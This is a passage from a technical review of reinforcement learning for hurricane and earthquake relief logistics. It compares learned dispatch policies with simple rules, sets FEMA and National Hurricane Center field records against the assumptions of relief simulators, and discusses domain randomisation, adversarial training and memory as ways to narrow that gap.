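| Persistent disruption | 0.325 | 0.353 |
| Progressive worsening | 0.268 | 0.305 |
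| Aftershock | 0.316 | 0.326 |

The pattern fits, since the rule does better only when conditions soon improve. But each row in the table is based on only four test disruptions, and the only statistically significant difference is for early recovery, where the rule did better.

The week-long relief problem that van Steenbergen and colleagues simulated meets all three conditions, which makes it a harder test of the explanation. Their simple rule sends drones to any district that has gone two periods without supplies, then sends the remaining supplies by truck to the district with the highest deprivation cost. PPO beat this rule with one to four districts and lost to it with five and six. In the case based on the 2015 Nepal earthquake, with 13 districts and drones, PPO's plan cost 30% more than the rule's, while the plan from another learned method, a linear value function, cost 11% less. The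 three conditions alone therefore can't determine whether a trained policy will beat a simple rule, because the result also depends on the algorithm.

The rule performed much worse when the drones were removed from the Nepal case. It could supply only one district per period, its total cost reached 92,423, and the longest wait was 84 hours. The best learned method reduced the cost to 40,094, and re-optimisation did better still, at 37,172. As the explanation predicts, the emergency was too complicated for the rule. The ranking was similar in *Event-Driven Deep RL Dispatcher for Post-Storm Distribution System Restoration*, where the learned policy for repair crews beat fast rules and came close to an optimiser that repeatedly re-solved the problem.

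Learned routes can also do worse when the routing leaves out part of the travel time. Tsai, Rastogi and colleagues (2021), in *Routing algorithms as tools for integrating social distancing with emergency evacuation*, compared learned routes with a standard routing rule, the sweep algorithm, for collecting residents before a hurricane, using New Orleans's evacuation plan and population. When trips ended at the edge of the neighbourhood, the learned routes were faster in two-thirds of cases, by up to 40%. But the learned method sometimes sent vehicles back before they were full, which meant more trips. When the researchers added up to two hours of travel to a central shelter for each trip, the learned routes took as much as 75% longer than the rule's. The learned routes never saved enough time to move an evacuation into a better category of the city's timetable.

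Commercial stock control provides a clear counterexample to the other half of the explanation, that rules suffice elsewhere. In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025), a plain learning agent outperformed established rules on an ordering problem that involves no choice between places. The problem is difficult because orders take time to arrive, as they do at relief centres, so the agent has to account for stock on the way as well as stock on the shelf.

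The three conditions still help predict where a simple rule is likely to leave room for improvement. Whether a trained network can do better than the rule in those cases depends on the algorithm, the reward and how good the alternatives are. *gym-invmgmt* (2026), a benchmark for stock control across 22 scenarios, found no single best family of methods. The strongest realistic method was an optimiser that planned for several possible futures and was given the demand distribution. It reached 94.9% of the score possible with perfect foresight.

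Training and rules can also be combined. *DeepStock* (2026) describes a learning system built around a classic rule: order enough to bring stock back up to a set level. The researchers credit this structure with making full deployment possible at Alibaba, the Chinese retailer, where the system has managed restocking for all products in one of its consumer businesses since at least October 2025. Retail restocking is more predictable than relief after a surge and provides far more data to learn from. But the design would carry over easily to CoRe-MARL's centres. Equal sharing could remain the rule, with a network trained only to decide how much local demand each centre should meet before it ships the rest.

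## Where simulated storms and field conditions differ

The scores in these comparisons all come from simulators. The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and how it performs in the field. Nobody appears to have measured this gap for relief distribution, because a policy would first have to direct real supplies. But investigators have measured conditions during and after real hurricanes, and their figures can be compared with the simulators' assumptions. The most useful records are official reviews of Hurricanes Maria (2017), Ian (2022), Helene and Milton (both 2024).

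### Surge forecasts

The Daya Bay simulator uses a single storm track, and forecast errors in the Lido simulator grow to only 6 cm. Storm surge has been much harder to forecast in Florida. The table shows how the peak surge forecast changed for two places, based on *Hurricane Ian* (Bucci, Alaka and colleagues, 2023) and the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Milton*.

| | Ian, Fort Myers Beach | Milton, Tampa Bay |
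|---|---|---|
| About 64 hours before landfall | 1.2–2.1 m | 2.4–3.7 m |
| Later forecasts | 2.4–3.7 m (the morning before) | 3.0–4.6 m (two days before), then 2.4–3.7 m (12½ hours before) |
| Last forecast | 3.7–5.5 m (the same morning) | 1.8–2.7 m (3½ hours before) |
| Water level that occurred | 3.9 m | 0.3–0.6 m |

At Fort Myers Beach, the water rose above the range forecast a day earlier. In Tampa Bay, even the last forecast was at least 1.2 m too high. Surges at Venice are smaller and vary less from place to place, so a 6 cm forecast error may be reasonable there. A policy trained with errors of that size would not be trained for the larger forecast errors on a hurricane coast.

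Much of the error came from the storms' tracks. Milton came ashore south of Tampa Bay, and the wind blew the bay's water out to sea. The National Hurricane Center states that a track less than 30 nautical miles (56 km) farther north would have sent a significant surge into the bay. Bucci and colleagues report that from 2017 to 2021, track forecasts made a day ahead were off by an average of 66 km. A dispatcher loading trucks the day before Milton's landfall therefore had to prepare for both a severe flood and almost no flooding.

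Forecasters also deliberately base official warnings on a higher water level than they expect. Penny, Alaka and colleagues (2023) explain in *Operational Storm Surge Forecasting at the National Hurricane Center* that they use the level that the water has a 10% chance of exceeding, as a reasonable worst case. This makes sense for evacuations, because people can die in a flood they weren't warned about. But a policy that treated that level as the most likely outcome would keep trucks off many roads that stay dry.

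Even these cautious warnings miss some floods. Penny and colleagues tested the current forecasting system on 25 past storms. At 60 hours before landfall, the 10% threshold picked out about 80% of the measuring sites where the water later rose more than 6 feet (1.8 m) above the reference level. When the study came out, the official surge products also didn't include the timing of the surge. With a forecast of only the peak level, the dispatcher in the Hill and Harbour example would not know which district to serve first.

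### Roads and water gauges

In the Lido simulator, the gauge used to work out which junctions are passable never fails, and the Daya Bay policy receives the correct risk level of every road within 160 m. In a real surge, instruments often fail when the water is highest. During Hurricane Helene, a gauge on Florida's Steinhatchee River stopped transmitting at a record 9.63 feet (2.9 m) while the water was still rising, according to Local 10's *Helene rapidly strengthens through landfall, hits as strongest hurricane on record* (2024). The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Helene* puts the peak near the landfall site, an area that includes Steinhatchee, at 12 to 16 feet (3.7 to 4.9 m).

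When a gauge stops reporting, the effect on a policy depends on how the software fills in the missing readings. Repeating the last reading makes the flood appear to have stopped rising at 2.9 m, while entering a zero makes the river appear dry.

Hurricane Ian destroyed the tide gauge on Naples Pier and two temporary sensors near Cape Coral, and several river gauges failed before the peak. A working gauge may also be too far from the worst flooding. In Hurricane Laura (2020), the highest tide-gauge reading was 9.2 feet (2.8 m), but a survey team later found water marks 17.1 feet (5.2 m) above the ground near Creole, Louisiana. Penny and colleagues warn that such gaps limit how well anyone can check peak forecasts. The same gaps make it hard to check a training simulator in the places with the worst floods.

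Ian also washed away roads and bridges to Sanibel and Pine Islands, leaving boats and helicopters as the only ways in, a situation CoRe-MARL cannot simulate. On the mainland, the Myakka River flooded part of Interstate 75 after heavy rain. A simulator that models only the sea would have shown that highway as open. Storm reviews tend to describe road damage without counting it, so there is no good field estimate of how often a dispatcher's road map is wrong.

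### Requests and needs

In CoRe-MARL, each centre knows its own demand every day. After Hurricane Maria, requests for supplies were supposed to start with Puerto Rico's municipalities and pass to FEMA. But staff at FEMA's staging area in Jacksonville, Florida, told auditors from the US Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General that headquarters entered orders into the tracking system late or not at all (DHS OIG, *FEMA Mismanaged the Commodity Distribution Process*, 2020). The staff often found out what a shipment contained only after it had arrived.

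The auditors also surveyed the municipalities, which reported that the first food and water from FEMA took an average of 10 days to reach residents. Only 8 of 30 municipalities received enough water in the first delivery, and only 6 received enough food. The auditors sent out the survey a year after the storm, so the answers depend partly on memory. Still, a 10-day wait is far outside the range for which modellers usually choose their formulas. On the deprivation curve of van Steenbergen and colleagues, one person's deprivation cost is 107 after three days without water and about 6 million after ten, so a single district with such a wait would outweigh everything else in the total.

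The unit of demand can be wrong as well. When FEMA ran short of ready-to-eat meals, it sent snack boxes of items such as biscuits and sweets and counted each box as a meal. Puerto Rican officials counted about 12 boxes as one meal, and the two sides took about four months to agree on a conversion. By the officials' measure, a service ratio that counted every box as a meal would have been about 12 times too high.

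Needs can also outlast the simulated emergency. Asheville, North Carolina, went 53 days without clean tap water after Helene, while a CoRe-MARL episode ends after 20. Rain caused the damage in Asheville, but a surge can also ruin a water system.

### Shipments lost from view

In CoRe-MARL, part of a shipment may be lost in transit, but the receiving centre always knows exactly what has arrived. In Puerto Rico, however, FEMA lost track of 4,462 shipments, about 38% of its total, carrying supplies worth an estimated $257 million. Nearly all of them held food or water.

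Most of these supplies probably still existed. After sorting through more than 3,000 containers, FEMA reported that only 19 were missing, with contents worth $303,000, though DHS OIG could not confirm the extent of the loss because the records were poor. But dispatchers cannot send out containers they cannot find, and FEMA had location data for only 3.4% of shipments within Puerto Rico. This was partly because staff had not recorded the tracker numbers or checked that the trackers worked. Stacking the containers on barges and in yards also blocked the signal.

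The shipments that FEMA could trace to their destination took 69 days on average:

| Stage | Average time |
|---|---|
| From the mainland to Puerto Rico | 13 days |
| In FEMA's custody on the island | 48 days |
| From FEMA's custody to the final destination | 7.5 days |

The last stage most closely resembles a transfer between relief centres in CoRe-MARL, but on average it took nearly twice the simulator's four-day maximum. The simulator has no equivalent of the 48 days of waiting, because a centre can ship its stock at once, up to a daily limit. FEMA shipped 97 million litres of water between September 2017 and April 2018, of which 36 million reached distribution sites or the staging areas that serve them.

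Puerto Rico was an extreme case because supplies had to cross the sea and FEMA was dealing with several other disasters at the same time. Delays on a mainland coast should normally be much shorter, but a simulator built only for short delays cannot show how its policy would handle long ones.

### Departures from the plan

When a simulated policy sends 1,000 pounds of food to a relief centre, the food leaves the same day. In Jacksonville, FEMA's shipping contractor opened sealed containers, repacked the contents and listed them simply as "relief supplies". The contractor said it was trying to fill its shipping space while carrying both FEMA's goods and commercial cargo. Afterwards, nobody knew what was in some of the containers. DHS OIG estimated from FEMA's records that about 1,000 containers may never have left the port, and FEMA staff in Jacksonville put the figure above 1,500. The auditors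 made no finding about the contractor's responsibility.

FEMA also departed from its own rules to move supplies faster. It let the contractor break the seals and did not demand proof of delivery. When the auditors asked for the paperwork on 90 shipments, FEMA could not provide it for 86. Within Puerto Rico, 538 shipments were each delayed about nine days at one of the contractor's yards.

Drivers change the plan on a smaller scale when they turn back at a flooded underpass or give water to people along the way, but figures for this are much harder to find. The policy has the same problem in each case, because its orders always took effect in training. Unless its observation includes confirmed deliveries, it will keep planning as though the truck had arrived.

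### Failed communications

The relief centres that Chowdhury and colleagues simulate don't need instructions from a central computer, which is an advantage when the network fails, but they still rely on one another's daily service reports. Hurricane Maria left all 3.7 million residents of Puerto Rico without electricity and put 95% of cell towers out of service. In an outage on that scale, the centres would all stop receiving these reports at once.

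A storm that knocks out the regional network can cut off all the relief centres in an evening. A simulation that deletes each centre's reports independently at random would almost never reproduce this. If each of six centres lost contact on 5% of days, all six would lose contact on the same day about once in 64 million days.

Reports tend to be missing from the places with the worst damage. If the software records a missing report as zero demand, the policy will send supplies away from those places, because a district of 1,500 people with no phone service would look the same as one where everyone had enough water.

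### How small errors add up

Many of these differences are large, but even small errors in a simulator can matter over a long emergency. Suppose an episode has T decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The simulator gives the correct rewards, but its probabilities for the next state are off by at most ε in *total variation*, which means that its probability for any event is within ε of the true one. For example, if ε = 0.02 and a bridge has a 10% chance of closing, the simulator's probability is between 8% and 12%.

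Let $D_k$ be the largest possible error in the policy's value when k decisions remain.

1. With one decision left, only one reward remains, and the simulator has it right. So $D_1 = 0$.
2. With two decisions left, the next state is worth between 0 and 1. Moving a probability of ε from the best next state to the worst changes the average by at most ε. So $D_2 \le \varepsilon$.
3. With k decisions left, the next state is worth between 0 and k − 1, so wrong probabilities can add an error of at most ε(k − 1). The simulator's value for that next state may already be wrong by $D_{k-1}$.

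The third step gives

$$D_k \le D_{k-1} + \varepsilon\,(k-1)$$

and adding up the steps from the last decision back to the first gives

$$D_T \le \varepsilon\,\bigl(1 + 2 + \dots + (T-1)\bigr) = \frac{\varepsilon\, T(T-1)}{2}$$

With ε = 0.02 and T = 20, the bound is 0.02 × 190 = 3.8, out of a maximum total of 20. Doubling the episode to 40 decisions raises the bound to 15.6 out of 40, so the possible error grows from 19% to 39% of the maximum.

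This worst case requires every error to do as much harm as possible, but one example comes close. In the simulator, a policy delivers supplies over a bridge every day and earns a total of 20 points. In reality, the bridge has a 2% chance of collapsing each night, and nothing gets through afterwards. The policy then earns 16.6 points on average, 3.4 fewer than in the simulator. If the bridge is instead blocked for only one day each time, the average loss is 0.38 points. The error builds up when the operation cannot recover from a setback, as on an island that has lost its only road.

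The 3.8-point bound applies to one policy. An agency choosing between policies could lose up to twice as much, 7.6 points, because the simulator might overrate the policy it chose by 3.8 points and underrate the best one by the same amount.

The errors also accumulate across a network. If the simulator is wrong by 0.02 about each of six independent centres, it can be wrong by up to 0.11 about the six together. The bound over 20 decisions then exceeds 20 points, the most any policy could earn, so it guarantees nothing. A policy may still do well, but only tests can establish that.

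### Short queues in training and long ones in testing

Too many things went wrong at once in the field to tell from the figures how any one mismatch changes a policy's performance. Sharmin, Camur and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner case in *Per-Shipment Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intermodal Freight Routing Under Hurricane Disruption*, although it concerns ordinary freight and is entirely simulated. Their invented network has 15 hubs on a square 100 km across, joined by 195 road, rail and sea links. Fifty shipments arrive at each of 300 time steps. A Category 4 hurricane strikes at a random time, cutting the capacity of nearby links and slowing travel on them. The links then recover at different speeds.

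At each hub, the policy picks an outgoing link for one shipment at a time. The reward favours links that bring the shipment closer to its destination and are not already full, and penalises waiting. The researchers trained independent PPO and a version with a central critic. The critic in independent PPO receives an updated view of the local hub after every shipment. The central critic's view covers all ten hubs that make decisions, but it is updated only once per time step.

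To save computation, the researchers let each hub handle at most 10 shipments per step during training. They removed this cap in testing because a real hub would have no such limit, and queues grew to 50 to 150 shipments. They also tested two simple rules, both of which use the exact state of every link. The nearest-route rule scores each link by progress towards the destination, free capacity and storm damage. The multi-criteria rule also considers congestion and conditions farther along the route, and holds a shipment back when the good links are full.

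The main measure is the resilience index, which compares the freight a method delivers after the storm strikes with its own rate beforehand. An index of 1 means that it kept up its earlier rate. These are the averages over 30 test storms, all without the cap:

| Method | Resilience index | Share of shipments delivered | Units of freight delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO, trained with the cap | 1.044 | 0.585 | 262,090 |
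| Central critic, trained with the cap | 0.811 | 0.474 | 211,235 |
| Central critic, retrained without the cap | 1.018 | 0.454 | 201,895 |
| Nearest-route rule | 1.043 | 0.526 | 232,636 |
| Multi-criteria rule | 1.053 | 0.556 | 250,266 |

Without the cap, the policy trained with the central critic returned to its pre-storm rate in only 30% of the test storms. When the researchers restored the cap during testing, the same network scored 1.030, which suggests that longer queues were the main cause of the failures. Retraining without the cap brought the index to 1.018.

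The resilience index overstates that repair. The retrained network delivered 4% less freight than the one that had collapsed. Its index rose because it also delivered less before the storm, which lowered the baseline for comparison.

Independent PPO was trained with the same cap and did not collapse. Sharmin and colleagues think its critic benefits from receiving the link capacity after each shipment, while the central critic uses information that goes out of date within the step. This could also explain why the central critic helped in CoRe-MARL, where each centre decides only once a day. But the study appears to test only one trained network of each kind, so some of the difference may be due to chance in training.

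Independent PPO delivered 12.7% more freight than the nearest-route rule and 4.7% more than the multi-criteria rule. The differences in the resilience index were not statistically significant. The multi-criteria rule had the shortest average delay, at 3.3 steps, compared with 8.9 for independent PPO and 45.5 for the nearest-route rule.

The learned policy's lead in freight depended on choosing links at random according to its probabilities, which spreads shipments with the same destination over several routes. When the researchers made it always take the most probable link, it delivered 20% less freight and the index dropped to 0.833. An agency could easily introduce this second mismatch between training and use by accident. Dispatchers may well want a system that gives the same answer whenever the situation is the same, and an engineer could switch off the randomness to provide that.

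The researchers then raised demand without retraining any of the policies. At twice the normal demand, the multi-criteria rule led on both measures, with an index of 1.149. At four times, independent PPO had the best index and the multi-criteria rule still delivered the most freight:

| At four times normal demand | Resilience index | Units of freight delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 1.105 | 373,287 |
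| Multi-criteria rule | 1.085 | 382,186 |
| Nearest-route rule | 1.038 | Not stated |

The 6.4% advantage the paper highlights is over the weaker rule, and the advantage over the multi-criteria rule is about 2%. Expected demand at this level is 1.8 million units, so both leading methods delivered only about a fifth of it, despite an index above 1.

Sharmin and colleagues conclude that learned routing may be most valuable when capacity is scarce. A further test gives this some support. They trained a policy on a network with less capacity and tested it with even less, and it reached an index of 1.281, compared with 1.058 and 1.019 for the two rules. However, the multi-criteria rule did best in the test with doubled demand, where capacity was about as scarce relative to demand. One possible reason is that the policy in the low-capacity test had trained under conditions closer to those of its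 test.

### Failure without warning

Training gave no sign of the collapse. The policy with the central critic earned a higher training reward than independent PPO (3,085 against 2,907), so a team choosing by training reward would have picked the policy that failed. Every training episode had short queues, so the reward measured performance only under that condition.

The policy's output doesn't show whether a situation is unfamiliar, because the network returns a decision for any input. The policy can even appear more certain in an unfamiliar situation. For example, a hypothetical policy chooses between two roads, and each shipment in the queue raises the first road's raw output by 0.1 relative to the second. The softmax gives the first road a probability of 73% with 10 shipments waiting and 99.995% with 100. If queues never exceeded 10 shipments in training, the second probability was never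 tested against simulated outcomes.

The policy's own decisions can then make the situation even less familiar. If it sends nearly everything down one road, that road fills up and the queue of waiting shipments grows, which pushes the probability of choosing that road even closer to 100%. In training, a cap of 10 shipments prevents this loop, so the policy never has to learn a way out of it, but in the field one wrong decision can start it.

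Poor records can create a similar loop in relief work. If a policy keeps ordering until 100 containers are recorded as having arrived, but 38% of arrivals go unrecorded, it will send 161. The extra containers crowd ports and yards, making it harder for staff to record what is there, so the recorded share may fall further. In Jacksonville, poorly recorded orders contributed to a backlog too large for the available storage, and FEMA had to open two overflow sites. No learned policy was involved, but one relying on the same records could have made the backlog worse.

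## Training for conditions the simulator gets wrong

The freight policy collapsed because all its training episodes had short queues. Nobody can foresee every such mismatch, but designers can train a policy on a wider range of conditions, or against an opponent that searches for its weaknesses. They can also give it a memory so that it adapts to the current disaster, and send people or drones to check the records for errors. Nearly all the evidence for these remedies comes from simulation, and some of it concerns robots rather than relief.

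### Random variation between episodes

Domain randomisation changes the simulator's settings from one episode to the next. The program might draw a new travel time, a new depth at which roads close and a new level of demand, without revealing them to the policy. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average value:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim \nu}\left[V^{\pi}_{M}\right]$$

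M is one version of the simulator, ν is the distribution the program draws it from, and V is the policy's value in that version. CoRe-MARL already varies the simulator to some extent, since its scenarios differ in severity, onset day and the roles of the centres.

How well the policy performs depends on whether the simulator's range contains the real value. Suppose a policy decides how many days of water a district should hold in reserve before its road closes. Each day of reserve costs 0.4 per resident, because another district could have used the water. If resupply takes longer than the reserve lasts, residents go without water for the remaining days, at the deprivation costs used by van Steenbergen and colleagues (3.8 for one day, 21.6 for two and 106.8 for three). The simulator draws the resupply time from a range of whole days, each equally likely, and the policy learns the reserve with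 the lowest average cost.

| Resupply time in training | Reserve learned | Cost per resident if resupply really takes 3 days | Cost if it takes 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 days | 2 days | 4.6 | 2,440 |
| 1 to 4 days | 4 days | 1.6 | 108.4 |
| 1 to 8 days | 8 days | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Training on transfer times of 1 to 4 days, the range in CoRe-MARL, works well if real transfers take 3 days and fails badly if they take 7. Training on the wider range covers both cases but doubles the cost when transfers take 3 days. It also assumes that the district can store eight days of water. CoRe-MARL's centres can hold only five days of ordinary demand, and training can't increase that capacity.

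Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, proved that a policy trained with domain randomization can lose little in the real world, and that over a long operation the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that one version of the simulator matches reality exactly and that the policy can get from any state to any other within a limited expected time. They also show that without the second assumption, the loss can grow in proportion to the length of the operation. Relief work often violates this assumption. If one of two bridges is about to fail and the only way to find out which is to drive over one, a policy that chooses the weak bridge loses the truck and can't use what it has learned.

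*Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) points out that the chance of drawing an accurate model falls exponentially with the number of randomized settings. If an accurate model needs each of ten settings to fall in the right fifth of its range, uniform draws produce one about once in 10 million episodes, and CoRe-MARL trains for 30,000. A policy may not need a model that accurate, but designers would do better to concentrate the draws on values that records suggest are likely, an approach that *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) studies. For relief, the records could include past shipment times and road closures, though they are poorest for the worst storms.

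The settings also have to be plausible in combination. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy can learn the wrong behavior from implausible combinations. A simulator that draws flood depth and water demand independently will produce some deeply flooded districts where nobody needs more water than usual.

In robotics, randomising simulator settings during training can bring large gains when the range is right. *GzDRL* (2026) trained policies to balance a pendulum on a simulated drone. Varying the drone's mass, inertia and motor response by up to 10% in training raised the average score from 440 to 643 in 1,000 test episodes with varied settings. The benefit may not show on an ordinary simulator test. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), policies trained with and without randomisation scored about the same in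 simulation. Varying the motor settings had no clear effect on success on the real robot, so the researchers had to find out by trial which settings were worth varying.

### Training against an adversary

Randomised training maximises average performance, so a rare but harmful combination of settings has little influence on the policy. Adversarial training adds a second policy that learns to make conditions worse for the first. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, researchers introduced the method in 2017 and found that policies trained against an adversary transferred to physical robots more reliably than those trained with standard PPO. The method gives no formal guarantee, because the adversary may fail to find the worst case.

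RESA, published in January 2026, applies this method to relief supplies. One hub, which never has enough for everyone, serves several areas over the first 72 hours after a disaster, split into equal periods. The policy's input is each area's level of shortage, and its output is the number of units to send to each area. The objective has the same three parts as the one in *DHL*.

The adversary has the same input. In each period, it picks one area and disturbs its demand, or does nothing. Its reward is the hub's reward with the sign reversed, which makes this a two-player zero-sum game:

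$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} r(s_t, a_t, b_t)\right]$$

Here π is the hub's policy, μ is the adversary's, a is the allocation and b is the adversary's choice of area. The adversary chooses only where the disturbance falls. The simulator draws its size at random, within limits set by the area's expected demand and an intensity factor. If the limits are plus or minus the product of the two, an intensity of 0.3 lets an expected demand of 100 units vary between 70 and 130.

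Training alternates between the hub's policy and the adversary. The hub's policy trains for several episodes against a fixed adversary, and total cost falls. The adversary then trains against a fixed hub, and the cost rises again. The researchers stopped when the cost settled. They interpret this as an equilibrium, but an adversary that had stopped improving would produce the same curve.

RESA also caps the penalty for any one period. In tests with ten random seeds, the cap made training faster and more stable and led to better final plans. But once the penalty reaches the cap, a worse shortage adds no further penalty, which weakens the protection that a convex deprivation cost gives to those who wait longest.

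The test case uses data from the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China, with estimates where no public records existed. The researchers compared RESA with a greedy rule, a rule that serves the neediest areas in turn, and deep Q-networks and PPO trained without disturbances. They also computed the exact optimum with a commercial solver given all future demand. On average, the PPO version of RESA came within 3.7% of that optimum and beat the baselines by at least 5.25%. Its largest gap from the optimum was 20.49%, after training at an intensity of 0.3 and testing at 0.9 with a disturbance in every period.

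These results are strong because the solver knew future demand, which no dispatcher could, and even the greedy rule received each period's true demand in advance. Drawing the disturbances from a bell curve instead of a uniform distribution made little difference. But the test disturbances struck random areas, so the 3.7% does not measure performance against an adversary that chooses where to strike. The researchers also left out a comparison with robust optimisation, on the grounds that it needs detailed information about uncertainty. RESA needs some too, because someone has to choose the intensity of the disturbances, and a solver that planned for the same limits would have been the most informative comparison.

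### A surge that hits neighbours together

The adversary's limits suit scattered errors in demand much better than a surge. If ten districts each expect to need 100 units, an adversary with an intensity of 0.3 can raise total demand in a period from 1,000 to at most 1,030. The hub can cover the extra 30 by taking three or four units from each of the other nine districts. A surge that raises demand by 30% everywhere brings the total to 1,300, and no district has units to spare.

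Disturbing every district at once wouldn't solve this if the disturbances were independent, because high and low values would partly cancel. For n districts whose demands each have a standard deviation σ and a correlation ρ with one another, the variance of the total is

$$\mathrm{Var} = n\sigma^2\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right]$$

With ten districts and σ = 30, the total has a standard deviation of 95 units if the districts are independent, 222 if their correlation is 0.5 and 300 if they are perfectly correlated. CoRe-MARL models this correlation more realistically. Its daily demand noise has a shared part and a local part, which gives a correlation of about 0.28 between centres, and the same hidden disruption affects all the centres.

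Many robust reinforcement learning methods let the worst case arise separately for each state and action, which keeps the problem solvable, as *Robust Successor Features* (2026) describes. *TCRL* (2026) trains against disturbances that are linked over time, and its policies also held up against unlinked ones. An adversary for storm surges would also need to link disturbances across districts. It could choose a landfall point and a storm strength within the range of past forecast errors, and the simulator could then work out the flooding, road closures and demand in every district. The RESA paper says its adversary could be changed to allow for linked demand, and it lists neighbouring areas with similar fluctuations as future work.

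### Memory of the storm so far

A policy with memory can adjust to how a particular disaster unfolds. In CoRe-MARL, if the disruption begins on day 2, its level on day 7 is about 0.5 in both the early-recovery and delayed-peak courses, but it is falling in the early-recovery course and rising in the delayed-peak one. The figures for that day look much the same in both, so a policy needs to remember the earlier days to distinguish them.

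Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give a small example in which memory is essential. A quantity x, which could be a stock imbalance, changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t$$

where u is the correction and a is either 1.1 or −1.1. Left alone, the imbalance grows by 10% a step in both cases, but with a = −1.1 it also switches between surplus and shortage. A controller without memory sets u = kx and needs a + k to lie between −1 and 1. That requires k below −0.1 in one case and above 0.1 in the other, so no single k works. A controller that remembers the previous value can use

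$$u_t = -0.21\,x_{t-1}$$

An uncorrected imbalance grows by a factor of 1.21 over two steps whether a is positive or negative, so a correction based on the earlier value counteracts the imbalance in both cases. If the imbalance starts at 10 with no earlier imbalance, its size over the next four steps is 11, 10, 8.7 and 7.5, and it keeps shrinking after that.

Relief networks are far more complicated, and the theory covers only versions of the simulator that are fairly similar to one another. Memory also can't help a policy detect a condition that hasn't yet affected its observations. For about the first week, CoRe-MARL's aftershock course looks like a quick recovery, and differences in severity between episodes make the two even harder to tell apart. By the time the second peak is visible, a centre may already have shipped its reserve.

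No relief study has yet measured how much memory helps. Chowdhury and colleagues used the same recurrent network in both of their learned methods, and they state that their comparison shows the benefit of central training, not of memory. Each centre also observes the day number, its previous action and the previous day's service ratios, so a network without memory would still have some information about how the disaster is unfolding. In Reveron-Fonseca's grid world, a clock provided most of the benefit that memory did. Retraining CoRe-MARL over several runs with a network of similar size but no memory would show how much memory contributes.

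### Better information during the operation

Inspecting damaged areas reduces the policy's uncertainty about field conditions. *A Multi-Agent Emergency Material Allocation Approach Based on a Markov Decision Process* (2026) trains one network, a variant of the deep Q-network, to direct two kinds of team. Assessment teams travel to damaged places and report needs and blocked roads, and supply teams follow with deliveries. An action mask removes any route reported as impassable.

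The researchers simulated the January 2025 earthquake in Dingri County, Tibet. The first test had six towns, 14 road links and one team of each kind, and each version ran 100 times:

| | Without assessors | With assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of meeting an impassable link | 9.50% | 1.56% |
| Time to complete the mission | 42.5 hours | 35.6 hours |

The version with assessors also rescued 11.34% more people, as calculated from deliveries and an assumed survival curve. With twelve towns and four teams of each kind, the average over 20 training runs rose from 5,592 to 6,233, again about 11%.

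The study's settings suggest that this benefit came mostly from road reports, although the study attributes it mainly to knowing true demand. Actual need in each town varies around the estimate with a standard deviation of only three people, and even the smallest town has an estimated 176 people in need, so the estimates are nearly right before anyone checks them. Estimates in a real disaster are less accurate, and accurate counts could help much more there.

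The comparison also removes the assessors instead of giving them other work. It shows that four assessment teams and four supply teams did better than four supply teams alone, but not whether eight supply teams would have done even better. Adding assessment teams stopped helping beyond about five, so an agency with spare staff should compare different splits of the same total.

After a surge, the water that blocks relief trucks may also block the people assessing the roads. Drones can fly over it, and Gong, Sheu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Route Optimization in Post-Disaster Road Assessment*, trained a network to plan their routes. Each road has a value for being checked, and the network is trained to collect as much value as possible before the drones must return, usually within 30 to 60 minutes. A drone checks a road by flying along it but can fly directly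 to the next one. To handle both kinds of flight, the researchers put an artificial stop in the middle of each road, and the network builds a route stop by stop.

Training took a little over three hours on one graphics processor, using invented road networks. The trained network planned routes in one or two seconds. The researchers report that it collected 20–71% more value than a time-limited commercial solver and 23–35% more than hand-designed heuristics. Its lead was smaller on easy problems. With two drones, 100 roads and a 30-minute limit, the solver came within 6% of the network's result when given 2,000 seconds. On the real road map of Anaheim, California, with 914 links, the learned routes beat the solver's by 16–27% even when the solver had 10,000 seconds.

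The planning problem is therefore largely solved for calm weather. The simulations of these drones, like those of the delivery drones, leave out wind. A road may also flood within two hours of being checked.

Each road's value is a random number from 1 to 10, but checking a road helps a dispatcher only if the result could change a decision. Suppose the main road to a district takes one hour and has a 30% chance of being blocked, and the detour takes three. A truck that meets the blockage loses an hour and then takes the detour, so trying the main road first takes 1.9 hours on average. A drone report cuts the average to 1.6 hours, saving 18 minutes, but it saves nothing if no truck is due to use the road. Gong and colleagues didn't test the effect on deliveries. The natural next step would be to link the values to the dispatcher's pending choices.

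### The price in ordinary storms

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that a policy trained on widely different conditions may behave conservatively even in normal ones. RESA's designers also call their method inherently conservative. A dispatcher following an overly cautious policy could end up keeping warehouses full and sending supplies on long detours around roads that stay dry.

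Robust training sometimes causes only a small measured loss of performance in ordinary conditions. *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation* (2025) tested it on a simulated pendulum whose motor sometimes pushes the wrong way. The ordinary version trained for reversals 10% of the time, and the robust version allowed for up to 25%. With reversals at 0 or 5%, the two scored about the same. At 25%, the robust version led by at least about 125 points, on average over ten training runs. In *GzDRL*, the randomised policy scored 7% lower during training (398 against 428), but it was learning under harder conditions, so this gap is a poor measure of what it would lose in ordinary use.

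*Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning* (2025) describes the exchange as fewer very bad outcomes for less reward in the best ones, and predicts that it will help most where a mistake loses more than a good decision gains. Relief fits that description because deprivation cost rises steeply the longer people go without supplies. In the water example, training on the wider range raises the cost per resident by 1.6 when resupply takes three days and lowers it by 105.2 when resupply takes seven. If those are the only two possibilities, the larger reserve lowers the cost on average once resupply takes seven days in more than about one storm in 67. For an agency that put the cost of three days without water at 10 instead of 106.8, the threshold would be about one storm in six.

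## Constraints on what the policy may do

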